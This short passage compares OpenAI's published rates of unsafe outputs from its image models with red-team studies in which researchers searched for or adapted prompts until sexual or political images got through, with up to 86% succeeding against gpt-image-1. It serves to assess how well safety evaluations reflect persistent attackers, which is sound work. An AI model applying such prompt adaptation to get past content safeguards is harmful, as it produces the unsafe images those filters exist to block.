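OpenAI's September figure of 2.07% for sexual content on Images 2.0 is close to the 3.3% that RISE achieved for nudity on GPT-Image-2. This may be a coincidence, since OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and RISE searched for prompts that worked on this service.

The political results show that a low success rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of what happens when someone keeps trying. In OpenAI's September test, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 1.06% of political prompts. None of Choi and colleagues' 240 unaltered requests succeeded against the older gpt-image-1, but after they adapted the prompts, up to 86% did.

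OpenAI says its test prompts are much more challenging than typical requests, so its rates don't describe ordinary use either. Multiplying 1% by the 4 billion images that people make each week would greatly overstate the number of unsafe ones.
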